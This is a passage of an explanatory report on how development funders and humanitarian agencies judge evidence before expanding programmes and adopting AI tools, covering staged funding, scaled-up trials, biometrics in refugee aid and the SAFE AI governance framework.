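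Finally, medicine can rely on averages in a way that the law on benefits and asylum cannot. If a drug saves six patients for each one it kills, and nobody can tell in advance which patient will die, doctors may reasonably give it to all seven. But a claimant who meets the conditions for a benefit has a right to it, even if the new system makes fewer mistakes overall. Even if a trial shows that a system reduces exclusion errors (wrongful denials of a benefit or protection), the agency still owes each person it wrongly refuses a way to discover the error and have it corrected.

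## How development economics decides what to expand

No regulator like the FDA checks whether an anti-poverty programme works before it reaches people, so whoever pays for the programme sets the evidence threshold. Some funders set a high one, and development economists provide the evidence through randomised trials much like those in medicine, in which some villages, schools or households get a programme and others do not. But a funder's threshold applies only to those who want its money, so a government that can pay for a programme itself may face no threshold.

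### Paying for evidence in stages

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) began in 2010 as a division of USAID, the US government's aid agency. It matched the size of a grant to the strength of the evidence. According to Agrilinks' *Open Call for Proposals from USAID’s Development Innovation Ventures*, a team could get up to $200,000 for a proof of concept, $1.5 million for testing and $5 million for expansion.

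DIV closed when the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, which put more than 100 active awards at risk, according to Devex's *New fund revives USAID’s ‘discovery engine’ outside of government*. It reopened in February 2026 as an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund. Newsday (2026) reports that two private donors gave $48 million and that the fund hopes to award $25 million a year, a little over half of DIV's old budget.

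The grants for testing and expansion are smaller now, but the principle is the same. According to DIV Fund's *What We Fund*, applicants for a first-stage grant of up to $200,000 need only a credible account of how their idea would help and a plan for learning whether it does. Applicants for a second-stage grant, usually under $500,000, must have completed a successful pilot. If they hope governments or donors will eventually pay for the programme, they must use the grant to produce credible evidence of cause and effect, unless it already exists. For a third-stage grant of up to $1.5 million, they must have that evidence when they apply.

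Suppose a fund starts with 100 ideas, of which 20 pass the first stage and 5 pass the second. It spends $20 million on pilots at $200,000 each, $10 million on tests at $500,000 each, and $7.5 million on expansions at $1.5 million each. Expanding all 100 ideas at once would cost $150 million, and most of that money would go to ideas that fail. Funding in stages also exposes fewer people to the failures.

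The DIV Fund lets a company that plans to sell its product show that there is a market instead of running a trial of the product's effects. This is reasonable for a stove or a solar lamp, which the buyers use themselves, but not for fraud-scoring software, which a benefits office buys and uses on claimants. Under the fund's rules, software meant for governments would need evidence of its effects before a third-stage grant.

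### A bar that moves with the budget

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends grants in global health and poverty, compares every programme with the good done by giving a dollar to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, counting only what that person can then buy (GiveWell, 2026). It treats doubling such a person's consumption for a year as one unit of value. A dollar given this way produces about 0.003 units, so a unit costs roughly $330. As of May 2026, a programme had to do an estimated six times as much good per dollar as this benchmark, or produce a unit for about $55.

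GiveWell's funding bar depends partly on how much money it expects to have. When it expects more, it can lower the bar and fund programmes it would otherwise turn down. A programme estimated at eight times the benchmark passes today but would fail if the bar rose to ten, even with no new evidence about it.

GiveWell's bar can be added to the basic rule. Let B be the good a programme does per dollar if it works, H the harm it does per dollar if it fails, and c the bar, all in multiples of the benchmark. The programme is worth funding only if pB − (1 − p)H exceeds c, or

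p > (H + c) / (H + B).

Suppose a programme would do 20 times as much good as the benchmark if it worked and nothing if it failed. If a funder's bar is 6 times the benchmark, the probability of success, p, has to exceed only 6/20, or 0.3, so the funder could reasonably back a programme that will probably fail. If failure would also do harm, H, equal to 10 times the benchmark's benefit, the threshold rises to 16/30, or 0.53. A low threshold makes sense when the main cost of failure is wasted money, but an agency that adopts it for a system that can wrongly stop someone's food or income has left out the harm done by failure.

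GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and also considers other factors, such as an organisation's track record. The estimates rely partly on guesses about whether a programme will work as well in use as it did in a trial, and several promising programmes have worked less well in use.

### Why one good trial is not enough

In 2009, Kenya's government announced it would fund extra primary school teachers on short contracts. Charities had already tested such schemes and found they raised test scores cheaply. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the government could do the same. They randomly assigned 192 government schools to three equal groups. One group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, another got one through the education ministry on identical terms, and the third got none.

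An extra teacher raised test scores in World Vision's schools by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 57th. In the ministry's schools, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. But the ministry's schools happened to start with higher scores, and the estimated effect there depends on how the analysis adjusts for this, which makes the gap between the two groups less certain.

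The researchers are more tentative about the reasons. The national teachers' union opposed the programme and demanded permanent jobs for everyone the government hired. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* that the ministry's teachers were less likely to believe their contracts depended on performance. They were present 63% of the time, compared with 73% for World Vision's teachers, and waited longer for their pay.

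In October 2010, four months into the trial and before the results were in, political pressure from outside the education ministry led the government to hire 18,000 contract teachers across the country. Their contracts were non-renewable, so they could not earn an extension by teaching well. Some versions of the contract had raised scores even under the ministry, but Bold and colleagues report that the government did not use those versions nationally.

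In Bangladesh, the same organisation ran the programme as it grew. Farm labourers in the north run short of work and food every autumn before the rice harvest. No Lean Season, a programme of the charity Evidence Action, lent poor households enough for someone to travel to another part of the country and find work. In the first trial, in 2008, the offer of a grant or loan raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%, and VoxDev's *The path to scale* reports that people in those households ate 550 to 700 more calories a day. A trial in 2013 failed, possibly because of political violence that year, but one in 2014, larger than the first, succeeded. GiveWell weighed all three and made No Lean Season one of its top charities in 2017.

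That autumn the programme offered loans to 158,155 households, compared with 16,268 the year before, and Evidence Action had researchers test it again. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* (2018) reports that the researchers found no effect on migration, income or food consumption. GiveWell had assumed that the programme would achieve 80% of the extra migration seen in the most successful part of the 2014 trial. It cut that figure to 40%, which halved the estimated benefit per dollar, and removed the programme from its list of top charities.

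Evidence Action closed No Lean Season in 2019, partly because of the trial. The charity's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* also cites its break with the local organisation that ran the programme, over bribery allegations that an outside investigation could not confirm, and the year or two that rebuilding would have taken.

*External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a second large round in 2018 and reports an effect of 6 percentage points, compared with 25 to 40 in the successful pilots. The effect was 12 points in the two districts where the pilots had taken place and zero in six neighbouring districts. A later draft, *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (2023), gives 12 points as the effect at scale, which is still less than half the effect in the successful pilots.

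Their explanation is that loan officers offered the money to the wrong people. In a hypothetical village of 100 households, 35 would send a migrant anyway, 30 would do so only with a loan and 35 never would. If an officer offers everyone a loan, migration rises from 35 households to 65. But if he has time to visit only 35 and picks those that would send a migrant anyway, every borrower migrates and his records look perfect, although the programme has not increased migration. After the 2017 round, 85% of officers said they had been given a target number of loans. The households most likely to migrate without help were also the most likely to remember hearing about the programme.

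The number of loans was a surrogate measure, and it misled the organisation because the officers were trying to increase it. A benefits office that judged its fraud team by the number of cases closed would create a similar problem, since the quickest cases to close may be those of claimants who don't know how to object.

Sometimes the first trials overstated the effect. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos studied nudges, which are small changes to how people are offered a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials.

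Suppose a letter's true effect is 1.4 points and a small trial measures it with a standard error of 3 points. By the usual convention, the result is statistically significant only if the estimate is above about 5.9 points. If journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate will be at least four times the true effect, even if every researcher is honest. The nudge units' figures avoid this problem because they include all the trials the units ran.

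The remedy is to test a programme as its eventual operator would run it, and to count the trials that failed. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global development, a Washington think tank, suggests that AI trials include a group that gets the version an agency could realistically run at scale, perhaps with a cheaper model or with ordinary officials checking the output. It also warns that the skill of the team running an AI tool may matter more than the choice of tool. A trial of age-estimation software with a hand-picked team of officers would therefore be weak evidence of how the same software would perform on a night shift at a busy port.

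### Randomising people who were not asked

When researchers assign whole schools or villages to trial groups, they usually cannot get consent from everyone affected. Ethics committees review many of these trials, but the principles they apply come largely from medicine, where a doctor can ask each patient for consent. In 2018, the philosopher Douglas MacKay tried to address this with a principle he called policy equipoise, which adapts clinical equipoise to governments.

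Under this principle, a trial may include a policy only if it is morally permissible and experts could reasonably think it at least as good as the best proven policy the government could adopt and sustain. The Kenyan trial could probably meet this test, even though a third of the schools got no extra teacher, if the government could not afford one for every school. The test is harder to meet for an agency whose present practice is poor. A benefits office with a long backlog could not justify a trial of scoring software merely by showing that the software might improve on its present practice. If the office could afford more caseworkers, and experts agreed that hiring them would work better than either the software or the present practice, both groups in the trial would be getting an inferior policy.

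Policy equipoise does not settle whether people must consent. In 2019, MacKay and Averi Chakrabarti argued that a government may run a policy experiment without consent if it has the right to govern the matter and collects data without violating anyone's autonomy. Governments already change tax and school policies without asking each person, and it would be odd to require consent only when they also measure the results. But the argument depends on the authority of whoever runs the trial. An aid agency does not govern the refugees it feeds, and the teenager at the border cannot vote in the country whose officials are judging his age.

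An experiment in Nairobi made these disagreements public. Aidan Coville, Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Susumu Yoshida worked with the city's water company, which was struggling to collect payment in poor settlements. In some compounds, staff visited customers to encourage them to pay. In others, chosen at random, the company warned landlords who were behind on their bills that it would cut off the water, and did so if they still did not pay. The researchers reported in 2020 that the visits had no effect but the threat of disconnection greatly increased payment. They found no significant effect on tenants' access to water or mental well-being about nine months after the intervention.

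Critics objected that water is a basic need and that the tenants, who had not agreed to the experiment, could lose it because of their landlords' debts. Some also thought the main result was too predictable to justify the risk. The researchers replied that the company already had the right to disconnect nonpaying customers and gave them notice, and that a company that cannot collect its bills cannot maintain or extend the supply to poor districts.

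The reply has some force, because the tenants would not have had free water forever without the experiment. A company that cut off the same compounds without a study would have attracted much less criticism, and nobody would have checked on the tenants. But the company's right to disconnect people does not settle whether researchers should help it disconnect a random selection of them. A survey nine months later also does not establish how a family managed on the days when the tap was dry. Policy equipoise does not clearly settle the matter either, because experts could be unsure which policy was better overall but fairly sure which was worse for tenants in the following week.

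Randomisation can also help protect people, because a comparison group can reveal whether a programme is causing harm. In January 2019, a truck fell onto a shelter at a Bangladeshi brick kiln and killed 13 workers. Five of them came from households in No Lean Season, and four of those five were boys aged 15 to 17, although the programme required migrants to be adults. Evidence Action checked the trials from 2014, 2017 and 2018 and found no evidence that its money had increased underage migration. Without comparison groups, it could have counted the underage migrants but could not have estimated the programme's effect on their number.

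Kathryn Oliver, who studies how evidence informs policy, told Newsday that trials are the strongest design for comparing a programme with the usual treatment, but not for finding out whether people consider the programme acceptable.

### Four levels of evidence for AI

A software engineer may use "evaluation" to mean an afternoon's test of a chatbot's answers, while an economist may mean a two-year trial. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) combines the two in a sequence of four levels. Thirty experts agreed on a fuller version in April 2026, with a minimum evaluation for each level. The Center for Global Development published it as the *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026).

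| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the system perform as intended? | At least 30 to 50 test cases with ideal answers, expert review, a safety measure, and pass marks set before deployment |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Automatic records of first and repeated use, conversations with users, and tests of improvements |
| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel or do? | A measure of behaviour, a short self-report, an early warning of harm, and a check against something outside the product |
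| 4. Impact | Do lives improve? | A comparison group, a sample large enough to examine important subgroups, control over software versions, and cost data |

Abrol and colleagues illustrate the first level with a chatbot that advises pregnant women. If a woman reports a headache, vomiting and blurred vision, the chatbot should connect her to a nurse at once. At level 1, experts check whether it does, and the developers repeat the test because the same question can produce different answers. At level 2, the developers check whether women return to the chatbot. At level 3, they might measure whether women recognise danger signs and go to a clinic sooner. At level 4, researchers compare the health of mothers and babies with and without the chatbot.

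A product should pass each level before moving to the next. Abrol and colleagues advise funders to look at level 1 results, including how often the system invents facts or gives unsafe answers, before asking for an impact evaluation. Developers should then establish that people use the product and look for early changes in knowledge or behaviour. A full trial is worth its cost only after that. In practice, the stages can overlap. *How AI evaluation works in practice*, by IDinsight, a research organisation that advises governments and charities, describes teams studying their users while still changing the model.

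The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo completed the fourth level before expanding Letrus, an essay-marking tool that gives students personalised feedback on their writing. The state piloted the tool alongside a randomised trial. Students who used it wrote more essays, had more individual contact with teachers and scored higher on national writing tests. The state then extended Letrus to all its schools, and six other states have since adopted it.

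The framework suits products like these, which people can ignore if they are no good, but it needs changes for people who cannot opt out. The first gate is low, since a system that gets all 50 of its test cases right could still have an error rate of nearly 6%. A system with a true error rate of 5.8% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 50. At a food distribution point serving 10,000 people, that rate would mean almost 600 errors. The playbook calls for pass marks before deployment, but the developers choose them in consultation with the product's owner.

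Levels 2 and 3 can also give false reassurance. Repeated use of the iris scanner shows only that the refugee still needs food. The user of a fraud score is the caseworker, who may like the software, use it every day and make faster decisions because of it, while claimants are worse off. For systems like these, level 2 should test whether people can get the same service without the system and how many choose to. Level 3 should test whether staff make better decisions with the output than without it.

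The playbook already includes a tool for this, the process evaluation, which checks whether the right people are doing the right things in response to an AI system. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* had argued for adding such evaluations to the original four levels. In Kenya, a process evaluation might have revealed the late salaries and absent teachers long before the test scores were available.

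The order of the levels is also a problem, because people start using the product at level 2 but nobody measures its effect on their lives until level 4. A pregnant woman who finds the chatbot useless loses a few minutes, but a claimant whose payments stop because of a bad score may lose his home before the trial that would have detected the problem begins. Where people cannot opt out, an agency would have to test the software more before its first real use, for example by running it in shadow mode, and then make that use part of the trial.

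### Are trials too slow for AI?

A Center for Global Development note on the growth in AI trials, based on two large registries, found that studies involving AI were on course to make up one in five new trials in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. The note raises the concern that much of this work will be out of date by the time it is published. The average AI trial is planned to last 11.3 months, during which the leading laboratories release more than three generations of models. The model that researchers tested may no longer be available when the results appear.

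Some in the field therefore want continuous evaluation. *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*, by the Agency Fund, a funder that helped develop the four levels, describes a rapid cycle of deployment, adaptation and improvement in place of a one-off check on whether a programme works. Fairless, in *Before the next pilot graveyard*, thinks many applications don't need a randomised trial if developers measure intermediate outcomes or run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product.

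IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a compromise in which researchers wait until the product is stable, then run one full trial comparing people who have it with people who don't. The developers then use A/B tests to check whether each new version does better than the last, with quick surrogate measures where the real outcome takes too long to observe. Researchers run another full trial when the product, its users or the alternatives have changed enough.

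This is a sensible plan, but A/B tests cannot replace the first trial. Suppose a benefits office's software wrongly refuses 6% of eligible claimants, and a new version refuses 5%. An A/B test would show an improvement. But if caseworkers without software wrongly refused only 4%, both versions are harmful, and comparing them would not reveal this. IDinsight acknowledges that the original result becomes less reliable with every change.

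Trials can also be quick. In Sierra Leone, Fab AI and Google DeepMind tested an AI learning tool with more than 1,700 secondary school students in eight weeks and found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics. Border and welfare trials will often be slower, because test scores can change in weeks but a wrongly refused asylum claim may take much longer to correct.

The argument that AI changes too fast to study is weaker for public agencies than for makers of consumer chatbots. An agency can keep one version in place while researchers study it, as the playbook recommends. Much of what determines whether a system helps also changes more slowly than the models do, such as whether staff override it or whether a complaint reaches anyone. If an agency chooses to update its software faster than anyone can measure the effects, old evidence covers less and less of what it is doing, and that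 does not justify asking for less evidence.

There is still little evidence, old or new, on the effects of AI in development programmes. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) lists better targeting of programmes, which researchers have already tried with cash payments in Togo, among six promising uses of AI. But the playbook describes completed studies as "still scarce" and calls for more research before anyone can be confident about the effects of a particular use. After a summit in India in February, J-PAL's *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* reported a dozen projects under way in its AI research programme.

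The gaps in evidence are largest where people have the least choice. The studies listed in J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence (PAIE)* cover subjects such as tutoring, job searches, maternal health, farming and lending, but none tests a system that helps decide whether someone receives food aid, keeps a benefit or gets asylum. Such trials would require governments and aid agencies to open their own decisions to researchers. The Center for Global Development found a government connection in only 10.7% of AI trials in the economics profession's main registry, compared with 14.1% of all trials.

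## How humanitarian agencies judge evidence, mostly after the fact

A development funder can withhold money for expansion until a trial has produced good results. Humanitarian agencies usually respond to a disaster first and commission an evaluation afterwards. The evaluation can show that a response went badly, but an agency doesn't need one before it starts using a new tool on people in a camp.

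### How the system began

More than 800,000 people died in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and almost two million fled the country within a few months. About 50,000 of the refugees died in their first month around Goma, in what was then Zaire, mostly of cholera and dysentery, although many aid agencies were working there. In 1995, at Denmark's suggestion, donors, UN agencies and charities began a joint evaluation of the international response. According to Aktion Deutschland Hilft, an alliance of German aid organisations, the evaluation had five studies, the largest of which covered humanitarian aid and its effects.

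The evaluators reported in 1996 that governments had sent aid in place of political action and that some charities had worked unprofessionally. They raised the possibility of international accreditation, a kind of licence for charities. Agencies mostly chose voluntary standards instead. ALNAP (2003) lists several of the resulting projects. One is Sphere, which a coalition of charities started in 1997 to set minimum standards for disaster relief, such as 15 litres of water per person per day.

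ALNAP also dates from 1997. According to ALNAP's record of one of its first meetings, a group following up the Rwanda evaluation wanted "a standing, independent capacity" to monitor progress. ALNAP took on part of that work, but its members include the agencies and donors whose performance it studies. It can publish guidance and criticism, but it cannot stop an agency from acting.

### Who evaluates, and what happens next

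The agency that ran a programme, or the donor that paid for it, usually commissions the evaluation, writes the questions and hires outside consultants. The consultants tend to arrive late in the response or after it has ended. They read documents and spend a few weeks interviewing staff, officials and some recipients. Agencies sometimes commission "real-time" evaluations during a response, and for the largest emergencies several agencies may commission one together.

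Most evaluators use criteria that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up in 1991 for development aid. ALNAP's 2006 guide adapted them for emergencies:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Relevance and appropriateness | Did the aid suit people's needs? |
| Connectedness | Did short-term work take account of longer-term problems? |
| Coherence | Did the response fit with other policies, including on human rights? |
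| Coverage | Did aid reach the people in greatest need? |
| Efficiency | Were the results worth the cost? |
| Effectiveness | Did the programme achieve its aims in time? |
| Impact | What wider effects did it have, intended or not? |

An evaluator could learn a lot about the food scanner this way. Under the coverage criterion, for example, she could ask whether anyone went without food because the scanner failed to recognise them. But she would be asking months later, and the criteria include no pass mark. *Insufficient evidence?* (Knox Clarke and Darcy, 2014), ALNAP's main study of the subject, points out that agencies have not even agreed on how to measure criteria such as appropriateness and coherence.

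After a critical evaluation, managers typically reply in writing, accepting or rejecting each recommendation. They may change the programme, and donors may reconsider their funding, but nobody is required to withdraw the programme. Knox Clarke and Darcy report that evaluators repeatedly find that agencies struggle to apply lessons from earlier responses.

### What counts as good evidence

Knox Clarke and Darcy distinguish evidence that people need help from evidence that a particular kind of help works. They propose six criteria for judging both. Evidence should be accurate, represent the whole group of interest, and be relevant to the claim. Measurements of children's arms, for instance, are good evidence of malnutrition but weaker evidence that an area needs food aid, since illness can also make children thin. It should also be clear how far the conclusions apply to other places, whether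 the programme caused the changes that followed it, and how, why and for whom the evidence was collected.

These criteria would be useful for judging software. Suppose a supplier tests an iris scanner on office workers and describes the test honestly. The results may be accurate, but they don't represent a camp where many older people have cataracts.

Humanitarian evaluations often did badly on these criteria. In an informal review of evaluations from 2010 to 2012, Knox Clarke and Darcy found that most relied on interviews and personal observation. These can produce good evidence, but many of the evaluations did not use recognised methods for them. One ALNAP member graded its own evaluations and found that the evidence was weak in almost every category and that many conclusions had little or no evidence to support them. An earlier review found that almost three-quarters of evaluations from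 2001 to 2004 had consulted aid recipients minimally or not at all.

Evaluators have particular trouble establishing cause. Suppose an agency drills boreholes and cases of waterborne disease then fall. If the people interviewed credit the boreholes and rule out other explanations, the evaluator will usually do the same, even though disease might have fallen anyway when the rains ended. Only an impact evaluation, which estimates what would have happened without the boreholes, can separate their effect from that of the weather. Knox Clarke and Darcy found that such evaluations were still fairly rare.

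### Should emergencies have a lower threshold?

There are good reasons to accept weaker evidence in an emergency. People may die while researchers design a study. Fighting or floods can keep interviewers out, and there may be no baseline data on how people were doing beforehand. Agencies often don't even know how many people live in an area. Money spent on research could also have bought food. 3ie's *Using evidence to rebuild lives* acknowledges that the need to deliver aid quickly often overshadows the need for evidence, even though 3ie promotes impact evaluations.

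Knox Clarke and Darcy agree that anecdotes may sometimes be enough to justify action, though they add that the action will usually be gathering better evidence. They also warn against exaggerating how little time agencies have. Most humanitarian spending in the five years before their study went to countries in chronic conflict, where programmes run for years. Delay can kill people who need food after an earthquake, but it does much less harm when an agency wants a new way to check identities in a camp that has been open for twenty years.

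Researchers can also run trials during crises. *Humanitarian impact evaluations*, by Theunissen, Dunsch and Heirman, describes several by the World Food Programme (WFP) and its partners. In Nepal and Bangladesh, some households received cash before a forecast flood and others received an equivalent amount afterwards. Those paid early ate more, reported better wellbeing, and less often resorted to harmful ways of coping, such as selling their work tools.

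This design answers some of the usual objections. Both groups get help, so the researchers don't have to leave anyone without aid to create a comparison. If they assign enough households or villages at random, the groups will be similar on average before the flood, so a baseline survey is useful but not essential. Before the river rises, though, the agency must still choose the groups and decide which forecast will trigger payment.

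An earlier study in Bangladesh, by Ashley Pople and colleagues, examined WFP payments of about $53 per household, made before the floods of July 2020. Households that got the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not. The later trials isolate the benefit of sending the cash early, which this study did not separate from the benefit of the cash itself.

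A trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is more relevant to AI. It compared letting communities choose who should receive aid with using a statistical formula to predict which households were poor. Theunissen and colleagues, who work for the WFP and J-PAL and want more such trials, report that community selection was as precise as the formula and cost less. An agency considering AI to select recipients could run the same comparison before adopting it.

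Randomised trials have typically cost $200,000 to $900,000, according to a World Bank estimate that Knox Clarke and Darcy cite. That is too much for a small charity's project but not for a system that will screen millions of people.

### Biometrics as a precedent

Humanitarian agencies have already spread the use of iris scanning to screen people who could not easily refuse it. In 2002, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, was paying grants to Afghans returning from Pakistan and suspected that some were crossing the border repeatedly to collect more than one. It began scanning returnees' irises and refused a grant to anyone whose scan matched one already in the database. Within about a year, UNHCR had scanned more than 200,000 people.

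A check of this kind becomes more error-prone as the database grows, because the software compares each newcomer with everyone already in it. Suppose the chance of wrongly matching any two people is f, and the database holds N people. Treating the comparisons as independent, the chance that a first-time claimant matches somebody is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

If f is one in a million, a newcomer has a 0.1% chance of a false match when the database holds 1,000 people, but an 18% chance when it holds 200,000. If f is one in a billion, the chance at 200,000 is only 1 in 5,000. Iris recognition can achieve very low error rates, so the system may have worked well, but UNHCR could not be sure without knowing the error rate under field conditions. The database also held no names, which protected people's privacy but left a wrongly matched returnee with little evidence to prove her case. Katja Lindskov Jacobsen,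 who studied the programme, argues that UNHCR was so confident in the technology that it gave little consideration to the possibility that the machine was wrong.

Agencies later used biometrics much more widely. In 2013, UNHCR and the WFP introduced fingerprint checks at food distributions in Kenya's Dadaab and Kakuma camps. In Jordan, Syrian refugees began paying for groceries with an iris scan in 2016. By the end of the decade, UNHCR held biometric records of several million people in dozens of countries. In 2019, the WFP suspended food aid to about 850,000 people in Yemen's capital when the Houthi authorities would not agree to controls that included biometric registration.

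The agencies did examine some of the results. In Kenya, fewer people collected food after the checks began, and the agencies reported savings of more than a million dollars a month. But the number of people collecting food is a surrogate measure for fraud. It falls when people can no longer collect twice, but also when entitled people give up because their worn fingerprints don't scan. To tell these apart, the agencies would have had to trace the people who stopped coming. To know whether biometrics were worth the cost, they would also have had to compare them with cheaper controls, such as better ration cards.

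Some of the most serious harms occurred away from the distribution point. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had shared data on at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees with Myanmar, the country they had fled. The data included biometrics that Bangladesh and UNHCR had collected in a joint registration. UNHCR said it had asked the refugees for permission to share their data, but nearly all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them it might go to Myanmar. An evaluation that measured only the speed and accuracy of registration would have missed this harm.

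In 2015, the charity Oxfam took the unusual step of imposing a moratorium on its own use of biometrics so that it could consider the evidence first. It then commissioned a review from The Engine Room, a nonprofit that advises on data. The 2018 review found little published evidence of the benefits and concluded that the risks far outweighed them in almost all cases. In 2021, Oxfam replaced the moratorium with a policy that allows biometrics under conditions meant to protect the people who provide the data. The moratorium showed that a large agency could keep delivering aid while it considered the evidence.

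Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, finds that adoption of biometrics has since levelled off and that support is now less common outside health and vaccination programmes. The main exceptions are a few global agencies and local organisations whose donors or security rules require biometrics.

### Humanitarian experimentation

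In *Do No Harm* (2017), Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Sean Martin McDonald call this pattern "humanitarian experimentation". They distinguish between managing risks that a crisis has already created and introducing new ones. A cholera outbreak endangers people whether or not an agency acts, but a fingerprint database can leak only if someone builds it. They argue that other fields have rules for experiments that introduce risk, but that aid agencies have tried out biometrics, data modelling and cargo drones without comparable protections.

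Aid workers do need to try new things. Treating severely malnourished children at home with a fortified peanut paste was once new, and many doctors thought such children belonged in hospital. But the people who developed the treatment recorded recoveries and deaths among more than 20,000 children before UN agencies endorsed it in 2007. The critique applies more strongly to biometrics, because agencies exposed people to risks without collecting the information needed to justify them.

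### AI use and shrinking budgets

AI is now spreading through the same organisations, largely because individual staff have taken it up. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) surveyed 1,729 people in more than 120 countries in January. About 95% had used AI for work and 75% used it daily or weekly, but only 9% said their organisation had integrated it widely. About 23% said their organisation had a formal AI policy, and 45% said it had none. Policies were least common in local organisations, at 13%, compared with 39% in UN agencies.

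Opinions of AI have changed faster than practice. Since the previous survey in mid-2025, the share of respondents who had used AI rose by only 2 percentage points and the share with an AI policy by 1.5. The share who thought AI had improved efficiency rose from 47% to 65%, and the share who thought it had led to better decisions rose from 38% to 54%. Respondents chose to take part, so people interested in AI are probably overrepresented, and part of the change may come from differences in who answered each survey. The survey also measures what staff believe about their decisions, which may differ from how recipients fared.

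Most staff use AI for writing, research and translation. Systems that affect recipients directly are harder to count. Coppi, who draws on 70 interviews, finds that most organisational systems are still pilots or experiments and that AI plays a marginal role overall, but British officials write that AI already influences who receives aid and how agencies detect fraud. Both could be right, since a few systems at large agencies can affect many people.

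Funding cuts make careful adoption harder. Coppi describes a collapse in humanitarian funding in 2025, after USAID closed, that left agencies more dependent on technology companies. Cuts make tools meant to save staff time more attractive and leave less money to test whether they work. They can also end long-established projects. DEEP, a data platform that aid organisations had used since the 2015 Nepal earthquake, closed in 2025 for lack of funds.

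### How AI gets in through procurement

An agency can apply an evidence threshold only if someone notices there is a decision to make. According to Coppi, AI often enters humanitarian organisations through updates and add-ons to products they already have. Procurement teams are used to buying a fixed product at the best price, and many lack the skills to assess software that keeps changing. Some look for AI by searching product descriptions for keywords. People who had worked on technology partnerships told Coppi that checks on human rights risks felt like box-ticking, with each party trusting the other to have done the real assessment.

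Coppi describes Karim, a prototype chatbot that a startup developed to support young refugees in Lebanon. It could give only answers that people had written in advance. The company renamed it Tessa, and the US National Eating Disorders Association adopted it for people seeking help. An upgrade added generative AI, and the chatbot began giving potentially harmful advice that the researchers behind the original had never written. The association took the chatbot down in 2023 and said nobody had told it about the change. The company said its contract allowed the upgrade. Any evidence that the original chatbot was safe no longer applied, and the association learned this only when patients were already using the new version.

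### The SAFE AI framework

The most detailed attempt to set a threshold beforehand is SAFE AI, short for Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI. CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with communication in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory, using British government funding. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), published in May, sets out the current version, which organisations adopt voluntarily.

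The amount of work depends on the risk. Tier 1 covers internal uses with advisory, easily reversed results, such as summarising notes, and takes a day or two. Tier 2 covers systems that influence priorities or the selection of recipients under human oversight, and takes one or two weeks. Tier 3 covers systems that directly affect access to aid, protection or information, and has no fixed timetable. The food scanner clearly belongs in Tier 3. Software that ranks families for a caseworker could be placed in Tier 2 even if the caseworker nearly always follows the ranking, although agencies are supposed to choose the higher tier when in doubt.

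A project goes through four stages, each with a decision gate at which the organisation can stop it.

| Stage | Question at the gate | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Is the problem real, and is AI the right tool? | An assessment of needs, reasons for preferring AI to alternatives, support for the expected improvement, and suitable data |
| 2. Design | Is the proposed system acceptable? | Risks and safeguards, limits on what the system may do, a way to challenge decisions, and a record of how affected people shaped the design |
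| 3. Development | Does the finished system perform as promised? | Test results, including performance across groups, checks of the supplier's claims, and agreed performance levels |
| 4. Use | Should it continue, change, pause or end? | Monitoring results, complaints, incident reports and regular reassessments |

At the third gate, affected people as well as engineers must test Tier 2 and Tier 3 systems, because residents may notice a mistranslation or a wrong assumption about who has documents. The organisation must also name someone with the authority to switch the system off. The companion *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a small pilot. If a Tier 2 or Tier 3 system deals with the public or handles many cases, the organisation must reassess it at least every three months once it is in use, and immediately after events such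 as a model update. This rule might have caught the change to Tessa, provided the supplier's contract required it to give notice.

This is a large improvement on waiting for an evaluation, but most of the evidence concerns whether the system works as designed. No gate requires an impact evaluation or a comparison with how cases were handled before. Monitoring can show whether the scanner has got worse since its launch, but neither monitoring nor an A/B test between two versions can show whether it wrongly turns away more refugees than staff with paper cards did. McElhinney and colleagues tell organisations to ask at the first stage what evidence supports the expected improvement and where it comes from, but they don't specify how strong it must be. They also leave testing methods and pass marks to each organisation.

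The organisation that builds a system also decides whether the evidence for it is good enough. The team that approves the system should be separate from the team that builds it, but both may answer to the same director. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the current framework as a foundation for independent assurance, which does not yet exist. They hope to set up an outside auditor in a second phase, which still needs funding.

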